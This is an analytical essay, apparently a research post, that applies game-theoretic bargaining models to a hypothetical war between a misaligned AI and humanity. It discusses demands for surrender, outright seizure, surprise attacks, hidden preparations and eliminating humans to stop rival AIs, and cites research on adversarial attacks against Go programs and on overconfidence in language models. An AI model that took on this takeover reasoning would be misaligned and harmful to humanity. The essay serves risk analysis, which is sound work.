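Choosing another way of negotiating would not help the AI either. Baliga and Sjöström consider a responder whose costs take one of two values, known only to itself. They prove that no procedure that leaves the responder free to fight gives the other side a better average result than an ultimatum. The threat of war is useful because it separates humans who would fight from those who would only say so. If the AI instead asked for little enough to satisfy the most determined humans, the others would keep more than was needed to stop them from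 fighting. Leventoğlu (2023), in *Bargaining power in crisis bargaining*, studies this problem more generally, for a side that has all the bargaining power and sets the rules of the game. In that setting, the likelihood of war and the procedure that leads to it both depend on what kind of information is missing.

Neutrality also depends on how each side values shares. The calculation treats half the stake as worth the same as an even chance of the whole. If humans are risk-averse and value a share by its square root, a certain 1% of the stake is worth 0.1 to them, as much as a 10% chance of winning everything, so a strong AI can secure peace by offering a very small share. If the AI still values shares in proportion to their size, and c_A is still 0.1, the risk of war is about 27% at p = 0.3, 19% at p = 0.5 and 10% at p = 0.7. At p = 0.9 it is below 1%, and the AI chooses to leave humans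 almost 1% of the stake instead of nothing. When humans are this risk-averse, uncertainty about costs becomes steadily less dangerous as the AI gets stronger, well before the AI could demand everything.

### When humans make the offer

So far the AI has been uncertain about humans. In Powell's 1996 model, each side is uncertain about the other's costs of fighting, and the current division of the stake also matters.

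The two sides take turns proposing a division. The side that receives a proposal can accept it, reject it and make a counteroffer, or attack. Until they agree or fight, the AI has its present share q and humans have the rest. Both sides know p, and each thinks the other's cost of fighting is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.

Powell calls a side dissatisfied if it would rather fight than live with the present division. When the sides agree on p, the AI's probability of winning, and fighting is costly, at most one of them can be dissatisfied. If p = 0.99 and the AI's present share is q = 0.05, the AI is dissatisfied unless a war would cost it at least 0.94.

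Powell proves that in this situation the satisfied side makes an offer and the dissatisfied side either accepts it or attacks, never making a counteroffer. Humans will never offer more than it takes to satisfy the most determined AI they think they might be facing. If several possible AIs rejected an offer in order to keep bargaining, the most determined of them could at best get a share worth as much to it as fighting, and would have only its small present share while it waited. It would therefore do better to attack at once. The same reasoning then applies to the next most determined, until no dissatisfied AI would choose to bargain.

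Humans therefore face the same kind of gamble as the AI did in the ultimatum game. If they offer p, the AI accepts whatever its cost of fighting. If they withhold an amount y and offer p − y, the AI attacks when its cost is below y, which happens with probability y. Their best choice is to withhold (1 − c_H)/2, unless this would give the AI less than it already has, in which case they offer no change. Humans with c_H = 0.3 facing an AI with p = 0.99 and q = 0.05 would withhold 0.35, offer 0.64 and run a 35% risk of war.

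An outside observer who does not know c_H has to average over its possible values. The risk of war is then |p − q| − |p − q|² if the gap between p and q is at most one half, and 1/4 if the gap is larger.

| Chance that the AI wins | AI's present share | Gap | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
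| 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.25 |

An AI with almost no present share therefore reaches the maximum at rough parity and remains there even if its power is enormous.

The pattern comes from two opposing effects that Powell pointed out in answer to Organski. The weaker side accepts larger demands, but the stronger side also makes larger demands. When the gap is above one half, these effects cancel. Each time p rises by 0.01, humans offer 0.01 more and withhold the same amount as before, as in the neutrality result.

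When the gap is small, the effects do not cancel. Many humans stick to the present division because the amount they would like to withhold is larger than the whole gap. If p rises a little, they still offer no concessions, but fighting becomes more attractive to the AI. The risk of war therefore rises until the gap is wide enough for all of them to start making concessions.

Powell found that the risk is also absent at p = q under other beliefs about costs and when the sides are risk-averse. The ceiling of 1/4, however, depends on letting both sides' costs range from 0 to 1. Powell also suggested that statistical studies of power and war might have reached such different results because most had not controlled for the present division, q.

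If the model is right about q, the risk depends heavily on whether an AI's share keeps up with its power. An AI with p = 0.99 and q = 0.90 would face a risk of only about 8%. But the model assumes that concessions do not change p. This is a serious limitation for concessions such as data centres or control over factories, which would make the AI stronger and let it demand more. Powell acknowledged that agreements that shift power may be an important cause of war, but left them out.

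As Leventoglu and Tarar (2008) point out in *Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?*, the model also gives the satisfied side all the bargaining leverage, even though both sides can make proposals. In this example the satisfied side is the humans, which is odd because they are almost certain to lose a war. Fey and Ramsay explain that the standard game does not let a country go to war in a period when it makes a proposal. When Leventoglu and Tarar allowed this, they found that peaceful outcomes became possible.

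The probability of war depends heavily on who makes the final offer. At p = 0.99 and q = 0.05, an ultimatum from an AI with c_A = 0.1 leads to war 1% of the time, whereas an offer from humans in Powell's model leads to war 25% of the time. The difference comes from whose costs are uncertain. The AI's uncertainty about humans' costs stops mattering once humans have almost no chance of winning, because few of them would then fight, whatever the AI demanded. Humans' uncertainty about the AI's costs continues to matter, because even an AI that is certain to win may prefer a slightly disappointing offer to the costs of fighting, which tempts humans to risk making one.

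### When the AI has little to lose

The 25% risk at p = 0.99 depends on Powell's assumption that humans think the AI might lose anything up to the whole stake by fighting, however strong it is. That assumption fits an overwhelming advantage badly, because an AI with such an advantage has, by definition, a c_A close to 0. Humans who understood this would not think they had much room to bargain.

Powell asked what would happen if a side's expected cost of fighting, and the uncertainty about that cost, both fell as the side grew more powerful. He showed only that the risk of war would still be zero when p equals q, and noted that the rest of the curve would depend on the details. The calculation below uses his model to work out one such case, but Powell did not state the result himself.

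Suppose humans think c_A is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to C, and the AI's present share is small. If they withhold an amount y, the AI attacks with probability y/C, and their average payoff is 1 − p + y − (y/C)(y + c_H). This is largest when y = (C − c_H)/2, which makes the risk of war (C − c_H)/(2C). If c_H is at least as large as C, humans do best to withhold nothing, and the risk of war is zero.

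For humans with c_H = 0.3 who face an AI with p = 0.99, the results are as follows.

| Highest cost the AI might have | Amount humans withhold | What humans keep if the AI accepts | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |

With C = 0.5, the gamble is worthwhile. Humans keep 0.11 four times out of five and otherwise suffer a war worth −0.29 to them, for an average of 0.03, compared with 0.01 if they withheld nothing. With C = 0.05, the same humans would be foolish to try. If they withheld even 0.02, the AI would attack 40% of the time, and humans would average about −0.10. They could gain at most 0.05 by holding out, far less than the 0.3 they would lose in a war.

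An observer who thought human costs were equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1 would put the average risk at C/4. This gives Powell's 25% when C = 1, 12.5% when C = 0.5, and 1.25% when C = 0.05. If strength brings low costs, uncertainty about the AI's costs shrinks much as uncertainty about p does near the top of the scale. Costs cannot fall below zero, so when everyone knows that the highest possible cost is small, the range of possible costs is narrow.

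That conclusion depends on what happens to human costs, because the risk of war depends only on the ratio c_H/C. Humans with c_H = 0.01 who face an AI with C = 0.05 withhold 0.02 and run a 40% risk of war, so a low C does not by itself make war unlikely if c_H is also low. If the stake doubled in value and war caused the same damage, c_H and C would both halve and the risk would not change. The risk falls only if the AI's possible losses shrink relative to human losses. A growing military advantage could plausibly have this effect, but a large p does not guarantee it. For example, an AI that depends on human labour or chips could still lose a lot in a war.

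C describes what humans believe, and they can be wrong. Suppose an AI's true cost is 0.01, but humans with c_H = 0.3 think it could be anything up to 0.5, perhaps because they overestimate how much the AI depends on them. They withhold 0.10 and put the risk of war at 20%, but the AI is certain to attack because it would lose 0.10 by accepting and only 0.01 by fighting. With these beliefs, only humans whose own costs were at least 0.48 would concede enough to avoid war.

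Fey and Ramsay prove something similar for every bargaining procedure. When costs are private and both sides know p, a side is at least as likely to end up at war if its costs are low as if they are high. Applied here, the AIs that would lose least by fighting are the most likely to fight. They are also the AIs that humans would be least prepared for if they judged AI systems by the more dependent ones they already knew. Announcing that it would lose almost nothing in a war would not help such an AI, because a dependent AI could make the same claim as a bluff.

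### Motives for resistance that these models leave out

These calculations all assume that the two sides agree on p. If they disagree, demanding everything can carry a high risk of war even when the AI is nearly sure to win. *Partial Information and the Puzzle of War* includes a version in which each side has its own estimate of its chances, and neither knows the other's estimate or costs. An AI that puts its own chance at 0.99 still demands everything, but with c_A = 0.1 the risk of war is 50% instead of 1%. This is an extreme case, because it treats humans as equally likely to hold any estimate of their chances, however strong the AI really is. Averaged over all values of the AI's estimated chance and its costs, adding doubts about strength to doubts about costs raises the risk from about 21% to about 34%.

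The models also assume that nobody values resistance for its own sake. Every c_H is zero or more, so only the hope of winning can justify fighting. A people who thought it shameful to give in without a fight would have a negative c_H. Baliga and Sjöström mention Christopher Blattman's argument that pride or ideology can remove any hope of compromise, but exclude such cases from their survey.

Even a small chance of facing such people changes the result for an overwhelmingly strong AI. Suppose p = 0.99 and c_A = 0.01, and the AI thinks there is a 10% chance that c_H is −0.05 and a 90% chance that it is well above 0.01. Proud humans value a fight at 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06, so the AI would have to leave them 6% of the stake to be sure of peace. If it demands everything instead, it has a 90% chance of getting the whole stake and a 10% chance of a war worth 0.98 to it, for an average of 0.998. This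 is more than the 0.94 it would keep by conceding 6%, so it accepts a 10% risk of war. Making the AI stronger does not reduce that risk, because these humans are not fighting in the hope of victory.

Finally, surrender leaves humans better off than defeat in the models. Humans who give up the whole stake are left with 0, while those who fight and lose are left with −c_H. This difference deters most of them from resisting an AI with p = 0.99. If people expected to suffer the same losses from surrender as from defeat, a 1% chance of winning would be enough to make them refuse a demand for everything.

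## The argument that a vastly superior AI has nothing to gamble on

The view that information failures need rough parity rests on a short argument about the AI's side of the conflict:

1. The AI would almost certainly win a fight (p is close to 1).
2. Winning would cost it almost nothing (c_A is close to 0).
3. The AI knows both of these facts.

The argument is that if all three are true, nothing humans might be hiding could change what the AI does. War might still come for other reasons, but not because of private information.

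In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this kind of position a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages large enough to dominate the world completely. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect something similar in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that if AI systems don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect. An AI like that would not bargain with humans, so it would not need to estimate their resolve.

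A Lawfare review of the book lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open, including whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity. Even if it would, the argument's premises are not enough to establish its conclusion.

### How little there is to bargain over

The bargaining range runs from p − c_A to p + c_H, but no share can exceed 1, so the range is at most 1 − p + c_A wide, however much humans would lose by fighting. With c_H = 0.15, it shrinks as follows.

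| Chance that the AI wins | AI's cost of fighting | Least the AI would accept | Most humans would concede | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.998 | 1.00 | 0.002 |

The sound part of the argument is that a vastly superior AI would gain little from learning human secrets, as long as none of them affected p or c_A. At p = 0.99, the AI can get 0.98 on average by fighting and can never get more than 1, so learning every secret would improve its result by at most 0.02. At parity, the same knowledge could be worth up to 0.30.

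With a narrow range, the AI also has no reason to leave humans enough to live on. In a dispute over land, an AI with p = 0.99 and c_A = 0.01 would concede at most 2%, but housing everyone at the population density of Bangladesh would take about 4% of the world's land, not counting farmland.

All of this assumes that the AI values the last hundredth of the stake as much as the first. An AI with modest wants would settle for much less. Suppose that 5% of the stake would fully satisfy it and that anything more would be useless to it. If it has a 99% chance of winning a war, and its losses from fighting would equal 1% of the value of full satisfaction, then fighting gives it 98% of full satisfaction on average. It could get the same from 4.9% of the stake, so it would prefer a deal that gave it 5% and left humans with 95%.

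Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, proposed building AI systems of roughly this kind, whose demands for resources would be easy to satisfy, in case robustly safe ones turned out to be infeasible. In Shulman's analysis, an AI's choice depends on how much it expects from cooperation compared with successful aggression and with failure. An AI that might defeat humanity but can't be confident of succeeding has a weaker motive to try. This is reassuring about AI systems of middling strength, but the reassurance disappears as the chance of success, p, approaches 1, unless the AI's demands for resources are small.

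### Surrender and seizure

"No information failure" can describe two very different outcomes. In one, the AI demands everything and humans surrender. This is coercion, which works by threat and needs the target to comply. In the other, the AI uses brute force to take what it wants without asking, so there is no negotiation to fail. Only the first outcome is peaceful. The AI gets almost as much from a fight (0.98) as from surrender (1), but humans who are attacked lose c_H on top of everything they would have given up.

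An AI that lost nothing by making demands would always try coercion first, since it could still fight if humans refused. But a demand warns humans of the threat. Suppose the AI would win a surprise attack with probability 0.99, but only 0.95 after a warning. With c_A = 0.01, attacking at once is worth 0.98. Demanding everything is worth 1 if humans surrender and 0.94 if they refuse. The AI should therefore make the demand only if it thinks humans are at least two-thirds likely to surrender.

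So a hidden fact about humans does change what this AI does, even though all three premises hold. If humans would have surrendered but the AI put the chance of that at one half, it would attack people who were ready to give it everything. The mistake would leave the AI only 0.02 worse off. The argument fails here because information about humans can be worth little to the AI and still change its choice when two options are almost equally good.

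Seizure could also happen with no uncertainty, even if humans offered everything. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which could threaten the first even if the people themselves had no chance against it. Suppose that humans who surrendered would later build a rival with probability r, that the rival would take half of everything from the first AI, and that a war now would prevent this. Surrender is then worth 1 − 0.5r to the AI, which is less than the 0.98 it gets from fighting whenever r is above 4%.

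In Fearon's terms this is a commitment problem, because humans cannot credibly promise never to build a rival. They might solve it by giving up the chips and factories needed to build one. Soares thinks the AI would probably find it easier to kill people than to make all its infrastructure robust enough that it could leave them alone.

### Ant-hills and the width of the middle

Goldstein's comparison of AI to humans who step on ant-hills fits the case of seizure. It assumes that the costs of conflict fall as the gap in power widens. In the model, low costs remove the AI's reason to make concessions, but the AI still has a reason to accept a surrender, which is slightly better for it than a fight.

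People never get a surrender from ants because ants can't understand a demand or carry out a promise. Humans can do both, so the comparison fits an AI that doesn't bother to make demands, but it poorly describes one that would find making them easy and useful. An AI with a large advantage in power could be either kind.

A much weaker AI might also have no use for information about humans. Goldstein and Salib describe a game in which humanity and a moderately powerful AI each choose whether to attack the other. Each side gets a payoff of 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. The AI does better by attacking no matter what humans choose, so it doesn't need to guess their intentions. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which the two sides fight even though each knows the other's payoffs.

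If trade made peace worth 6,000 to each side, the AI would do better to leave humans alone when it expected them to do the same, and to attack when it expected an attack. In this game, whether human intentions matter to the AI depends on what it would lose by breaking with humans, not on its chance of victory.

The LessWrong reader doubted that human-level power covers a wide middle range of capabilities, and could have cited Goldstein's own point that AI systems may speed up their own improvement. If AI systems did so, they would cross even a wide range quickly, and standard bargaining theory might apply to them only for a short time.

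### Whether winning would be cheap

An AI that runs in data centres needs constant electricity and replacement chips. If people operate the power stations and chip factories, the AI could win a war and then stop working. Its losses from fighting include whatever the war destroys and the labour it loses afterwards. Mohseni's model showed that greater capability does not by itself make an AI less dependent on that labour.

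This dependence gives humans something worth hiding. Suppose that p = 0.99 and that the AI thinks there is a 10% chance that engineers have secretly arranged to wreck its power supply if it attacks. Its cost of fighting is 0.60 if they have and 0.01 if they haven't, so a fight is worth 0.39 to the AI in the first case and 0.98 in the second, or about 0.92 on average. Humans who could carry out the sabotage might reasonably ask to keep 30% of the stake. But humans with no such plan would say the same, and revealing the arrangement to the AI would let it dismantle it. If the AI learned nothing from the claim, it would fight, and one time in ten it would end up with 0.39 when it could have had 0.70.

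That is an information failure even though the AI is nearly certain to win. A defender of the argument can reply that an AI with a hidden c_A of 0.60 never had an overwhelming advantage. The reply is correct, but it makes the argument depend on the premise about knowledge. The AI has nothing to gamble on only if it already knows that no such arrangement exists.

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, argues that even an unstoppable AI could lose a great deal by taking everything, and calls the formula "power + misalignment = doom" incomplete. Thompson's model starts with an AI that wants zinc for making paperclips and can either buy it from humans or steal it. If humans can punish theft, and punishing costs them less than the theft does, the AI buys. Thompson then weakens the humans' position step by step:

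- If the AI is too strong to punish but has rivals, people can flee to a rival, so the AI takes less in order to keep them.
- If there is no rival, the AI still has an interest in what people will produce later. It behaves like a ruler who taxes instead of plundering.
- If the AI has no long-term stake in humanity, people can refuse to produce more than they need to survive. A patient AI must then pay in advance for goods that don't exist yet and that it therefore can't steal. Thompson takes this from a study of bandits and traders in precolonial west central Africa.

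A simple example shows why an AI without rivals might hold back. Suppose humans produce one unit of goods a year and have ten units in store. An AI that seizes the store and ruins production gets 10 units. If it instead takes half of each year's output indefinitely, and values each year's goods at 95% of the previous year's, the total is also worth 10 units to it. At 99%, the total is worth 50.

An AI that rules in this way has a lot to learn about its subjects, such as how much it can take before they stop working or start hiding what they make. Information failures would return, causing strikes, sabotage and punishments that went further than either side wanted. But Thompson's result depends on the AI wanting what humans produce. If machines could produce more from the same land and power, the AI would gain by replacing the people.

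The AI could also benefit from waiting. If it planned ahead, it could put off any conflict until it had its own power stations, chip factories and robots, and it would then win with few losses because it had chosen when to fight. But waiting is also risky, since humans might build a competitor in the meantime or shut the AI down, as in Saklakov's model. An AI facing these risks might act early, when winning would still involve heavy losses and it could only roughly estimate them.

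### Whether the AI would know its own advantage

An AI with a 99% chance of winning can overestimate that chance by at most one percentage point, so overconfidence is harmless in the case the argument describes. The danger comes from an AI that wrongly believes it has such an advantage.

An AI may be unable to tell whether it has an overwhelming advantage or only believes it does. Suppose that, of the AI systems that put their chance of winning at 99%, nine in ten are right and one in ten is an even match for humans. Their average chance of winning is then about 94%. A system that took this into account would accept 93% of the stake, and humans could keep 7% instead of 2%. A system that trusted its own estimate would insist on 98%, and if it was mistaken, it would fight a war it had an even chance of losing.

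Researchers have not measured how well AI systems predict the outcome of a war, but several have measured how well language models predict their own success at ordinary work. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chances on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. Newer and larger models were not generally more accurate, though the Claude models became less overconfident as they became more capable.

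Barkan and colleagues' next experiment comes closer to a decision about fighting. Each model was offered nine work contracts in turn, and earned a dollar for each success and lost a dollar for each failure. The researchers chose the tasks so that a model had a 50% chance of being able to do each one. All the models kept predicting success more than half the time, even after repeated failures. Some, notably the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, learned to turn down more contracts and made much more money. The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates, and they lost money because the estimates were too high. An AI with the same combination of skills would bargain sensibly from a wrong value of p.

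Models seem to remain overconfident even when they judge finished work. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 difficult software repairs and then had copies of each model judge the results. GPT-5.2-Codex estimated its chance of success at 73% on average and succeeded 35% of the time. The figures were 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5, and 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini's estimates averaged 99% before any work began.

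Asking several AI systems did not help much either. In 87% of cases, the three models agreed before the work started about whether a repair would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing models to look for bugs, overconfidence fell by up to 15 percentage points. But GPT's estimates all fell by about the same amount, and it got no better at telling good repairs from bad ones.

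More recent results are less uniform. *Blind Spots* (2026) compares models on command-line tasks and finds that all of them overestimate their own performance, by 13 to 15 percentage points for GLM-5.2, the best calibrated, and by 38 to 41 for the small Qwen3.5-9B. In a preliminary study in *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked models to grade their own attempts at rebuilding existing programs from scratch. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes gave itself scores in the mid-90s for work that earned less than 50, while Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than ten points. On one especially hard program, both models guessed about 70, but the true scores were 7 and 14.5.

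Errors in how AI systems judge their chances in a war don't cancel out, even if they run in both directions. An AI that underestimates its chances accepts a smaller share than it could have won, which leaves humans better off, while one that overestimates them makes demands that humans have good reason to refuse. The AI systems that start wars would therefore tend to be those that overestimate their chances, even if AI systems were well calibrated on average.

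These studies are only indirect evidence about a superior AI. The models were working near the limit of their abilities, where there is a lot of room for overestimation, and the best ones may keep improving. Barkan and colleagues warn that calibration could improve quickly. They think poor calibration currently limits some risks, because an AI that misjudges its abilities is more likely to fail or get caught. They may well be right that overconfidence would limit the damage an AI could do, but a failed takeover attempt would still be a fight that better information might have prevented.

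War would also be harder to predict than programming, because human opponents would look for the AI's weaknesses and there would be no fixed answer to find. Goldstein lists several reasons why a conflict between AI and humans would be hard to forecast: nobody has fought one before, it might be mainly a struggle over information and networks, and weapons designed for people may not affect machines. He uses these reasons to explain why the two sides might disagree, but they would also make the AI's own estimate less reliable.

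### The Go programs that could not see they were losing

KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, had an enormous advantage over people but was still wrong about particular games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent specifically to defeat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The opponent took less than 14% as much computing power to train as KataGo, and it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting.

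The opponent was weak enough at Go that human amateurs could beat it. It won by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, and it often detected the danger only one move before the capture. Searching longer helped a little, but KataGo still lost 72% of the games when it examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer.

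One member of the team, an expert Go player, learned the trick from game records and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He even won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically any opponent.

KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of the trick to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others:

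- Against a KataGo version trained on the known examples, a new opponent won 91% of games at a moderate search setting with a different trick, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason. Another opponent used a variant of the ring and won 56% of games against a later version that was searching much more deeply.
- They put a program through nine rounds of training against opponents that kept looking for new attacks. A freshly trained opponent then beat it 81% of the time at a moderate search setting, with less than 5% of the program's training computation.
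- They built a program on a different type of neural network, and it also lost to ring attacks.

In the bargaining model, these results mean that p can depend on something only humans know. Suppose an AI would normally win with probability 0.99, but there is a 5% chance that humans have found a weakness that cuts that probability to 0.03. The AI's average chance of winning is about 0.94, so with c_A = 0.01 it would insist on at least 0.93. Humans who had found the weakness, and who would lose 0.15 by fighting, would concede at most 0.18. The two sides would therefore fight, and the AI would probably lose. The humans could try to avoid this by proving that they had found the weakness, but an AI that saw it might be able to fix it.

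The Go attackers had advantages that humanity might lack. They could play against a fixed copy of the program as often as they liked, and losing a game did them no harm. In a war, humans might get one attempt against an AI that kept changing its methods. KataGo also can't reason about its own blind spots the way a general AI could. But a general AI would have far more ways to go wrong than a program that only places stones on a board. Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it seemed unusually easy to make a superhuman system robust there.

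## Whether humans would misjudge how far behind they are

An AI could know exactly how strong it was and still face people who thought they could beat it. A settlement needs the consent of both sides, so the humans' estimate of the odds matters as much as the AI's.

### How large an error leads to a fight

A disagreement of the kind Blainey described rules out every settlement when the humans' estimate, p_H, falls short of the AI's true chance, p, by more than the two sides' combined costs of fighting:

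p − p_H > c_A + c_H.

Suppose the AI's true chance of winning is p = 0.99, and fighting would lose the AI c_A = 0.01 of the stake and humans c_H = 0.3. The AI then insists on at least 0.98 of the stake. Humans who put the AI's chance at 0.75 would concede up to 1.05, which is more than the whole stake, so they give in to any demand. Humans who put it at 0.60 would concede at most 0.90, so they fight. The dividing line is 0.68, which means that humans whose true chance of winning is 1% will fight if they believe it is more than 32%.

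That margin for error depends partly on what the AI has to lose. The table keeps p at 0.99 and c_H at 0.3.

| AI's cost of fighting | Humans fight if they put the AI's chance below | Humans fight if they put their own chance above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.31 |

An AI that would lose a lot in a war will make concessions to avoid one, and those concessions can satisfy people who are somewhat overconfident. As the AI's cost of war, c_A, falls to zero, it stops conceding anything, and only the humans' own expected cost of fighting keeps their overconfidence from leading to war. They can misjudge that cost too. If they expected a quick war that cost them only 0.05, they would fight whenever they thought they had more than a 7% chance of winning. People who overestimate their chances probably also underestimate the cost,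 since anyone who thinks they can switch the AI off expects to win with few losses.

The AI can't solve this problem by learning what humans believe. If it knew that they put its chance of winning at 0.60, it would know they would concede 0.90, but it would still prefer the 0.98 it expects from fighting. So even if a vastly superior AI has nothing left to learn about humans, the war is still an information failure, because humans are the ones who lack the information.

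Humans also bear nearly all of the loss from the mistake. A war is worth −0.29 to them, while the AI would gain at most 0.02 by showing them how strong it was.

### Why Goldstein expects a large error

A disagreement of 0.31 about the odds would be large for two states that had fought before. Goldstein thinks it is much more likely between humans and AI. Nobody has fought such a war, and he gives several further reasons why people would find the odds hard to estimate:

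- Capability tests report the share of questions or tasks that a model gets right, and there is no obvious way to convert this into a chance of victory.
- Training finds whatever strategies earn a high reward, and no designer writes them down. People therefore have little insight into how an AI would pursue its goals.
- AI systems that behave predictably in tests can use surprising strategies in a new environment, and a war would be a new environment.
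- AI systems may make decisions in nanoseconds, and it is hard to say how much this would help them.

Goldstein accepts that these difficulties don't by themselves make the two sides disagree, since both might find the odds hard to estimate in the same way and reach the same answer. But he sees three obstacles to agreement. Humans and AI may analyse evidence so differently that they reach different conclusions from the same data. Each side may bluff, and bluffs could work better than usual because people are so unsure what AI can do. And many people may assume that AI systems will always be docile.

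When the AI's advantage is overwhelming, uncertainty alone tends to make people underestimate it, because p, the AI's chance of winning, is already so high that there is almost no room to overestimate it. Even unbiased people can put p below the 0.68 line. Suppose they think the AI is 60% likely to be overwhelming and 40% likely to be easy to control, in which case it would have a 0.05 chance of winning. Their average estimate of p is about 0.61, so they refuse to concede 0.98 even though they think the AI is probably overwhelming.

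People who consider AI docile make a much larger error. Goldstein says they in effect put their own chance of victory at 1, which makes p_H zero. In the model, they would concede at most 0.30. In practice, they might not bargain at all, because they would not see the AI as something that could make or accept an offer. Goldstein presents this as a prediction about people in power and offers no data on how many think this way.

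### Whether an AI's readiness to fight would correct the error

A strong reply to this is that a side's willingness to fight is itself evidence of its strength. Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, explain this with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. If both agree, they bet on who rolled higher. The winner gains 1, the loser loses 1, and each pays a small fee.

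If Alice rolls a 4 and thinks only about her own die, the bet looks good, because Bob's roll is lower than hers half the time and higher only a third of the time. But Bob will reason the same way and agree only if he has at least a 4, so when he agrees, she can at best tie. She should therefore bet only with a 5 or a 6. Bob can work this out as well, which makes a 5 a losing roll. That leaves only 6s, and two players with 6s would tie and lose the fee, so they never bet.

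Fey and Ramsay prove the same result for a large class of conflicts in which war requires both sides to stand firm. Suppose both sides chose war in some circumstances, and both knew when those circumstances had arisen. Averaged over those circumstances, each side's chance of winning would have to be at least its share in a settlement plus its cost of fighting. The two chances add up to 1, and so do the two shares, so adding the two requirements gives 1 ≥ 1 + the total costs, which is impossible.

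The humans who were 60% sure that the AI was overwhelming could reason like Alice. An AI that was easy to control would expect only 0.04 from a war, so it would not want one. If the AI is clearly willing to fight, it must be the overwhelming kind, so the humans should raise their estimate of its chance of winning from 0.61 to 0.99 and concede.

Slantchev and Tarar reject this argument in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011). They mainly object that in Fey and Ramsay's games, either side can impose a settlement on the other, even if the other would rather fight. In one of their examples, each side expects 0.25 from a war, and the settlement gives one side 0.80 and the other 0.20. The side with 0.20 would prefer war but has no way to start one, so peace follows from the rules of the game, whatever the two sides believe. Such rules make sense for a bet, which nobody can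 force on anyone else, but make little sense for an overwhelmingly strong AI, which doesn't need human consent to attack.

Fey and Ramsay adopted the rule to separate mutual optimism from other causes of war. In a later paper, *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011), they considered models in which either side can start a war alone, and found that mutual optimism is neither necessary nor sufficient for war. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether mutual optimism should count as a distinct cause of war. Neither paper gives overconfident humans much reason to feel safe from an AI that can start a war alone.

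Slantchev and Tarar also object that readiness to fight may be a bluff. In the dice game, agreeing to bet reveals a good roll, because a player with a bad roll gains nothing by agreeing. But as Fearon argued, a weak side in a crisis has a motive to look ready to fight, so readiness reveals less.

The model is an ultimatum game like Reed's, except that the AI is either overwhelming or easy to control. When humans make the offer, they can give the AI a share of 0.98, which it will accept whichever type it is, or 0.04, which it will accept only if it is easy to control. The large offer leaves humans with 0.02. The small one leaves them with 0.96 if the AI accepts, but leads to a war worth −0.29 to them if the AI is overwhelming. With these numbers, the small offer is better unless humans are more than about 75% sure that the AI is overwhelming. Humans who are 60% sure should therefore make the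 small offer, even though it will usually lead to war.

Whether a show of readiness would change humans' minds depends on how often a controllable AI would put on the same show. If they started out 60% sure that they couldn't control the AI, they would become more than 75% sure only if fewer than about half of all controllable AI systems would do so, whether by bluffing or by honestly overestimating themselves. Barkan, Kaddour and their colleagues found this kind of overconfidence in the language models they tested. That would give people a sensible reason to discount an AI's confidence, and they would be wrong to do so only if the AI really was overwhelming.

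Fey and Ramsay also argue that if both sides know war is coming and can still talk, one of them will always want to make an offer that prevents it. Slantchev and Tarar agree that this holds if the opponent can only be strong or weak, because an opponent that refuses a small offer must be strong. But they show that the argument can fail when there are more than two possibilities. In one of their examples, the opponent's chance of winning is 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75, and war costs each side 0.10. A side that is optimistic enough first offers 0.15. If the opponent refuses, that side learns only that the opponent isn't the weakest type, so it may offer 0.40 next, which the strongest type also refuses.

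Humans could make a similar series of mistakes with an AI. Each refusal would show them that it was stronger than they had thought, but not how much stronger. An AI planning a surprise attack would hide its preparations, so people could not use them to judge its strength before the war began.

### Overconfidence before wars

Everyone in the examples so far has reasoned well from limited information. Fey and Ramsay also consider people who reason badly. Some are inattentive. They learn from a warning when it comes but fail to notice what its absence implies. Others ignore reports they would rather not believe, which Jervis, Lebow and Stein (1985) called motivated bias.

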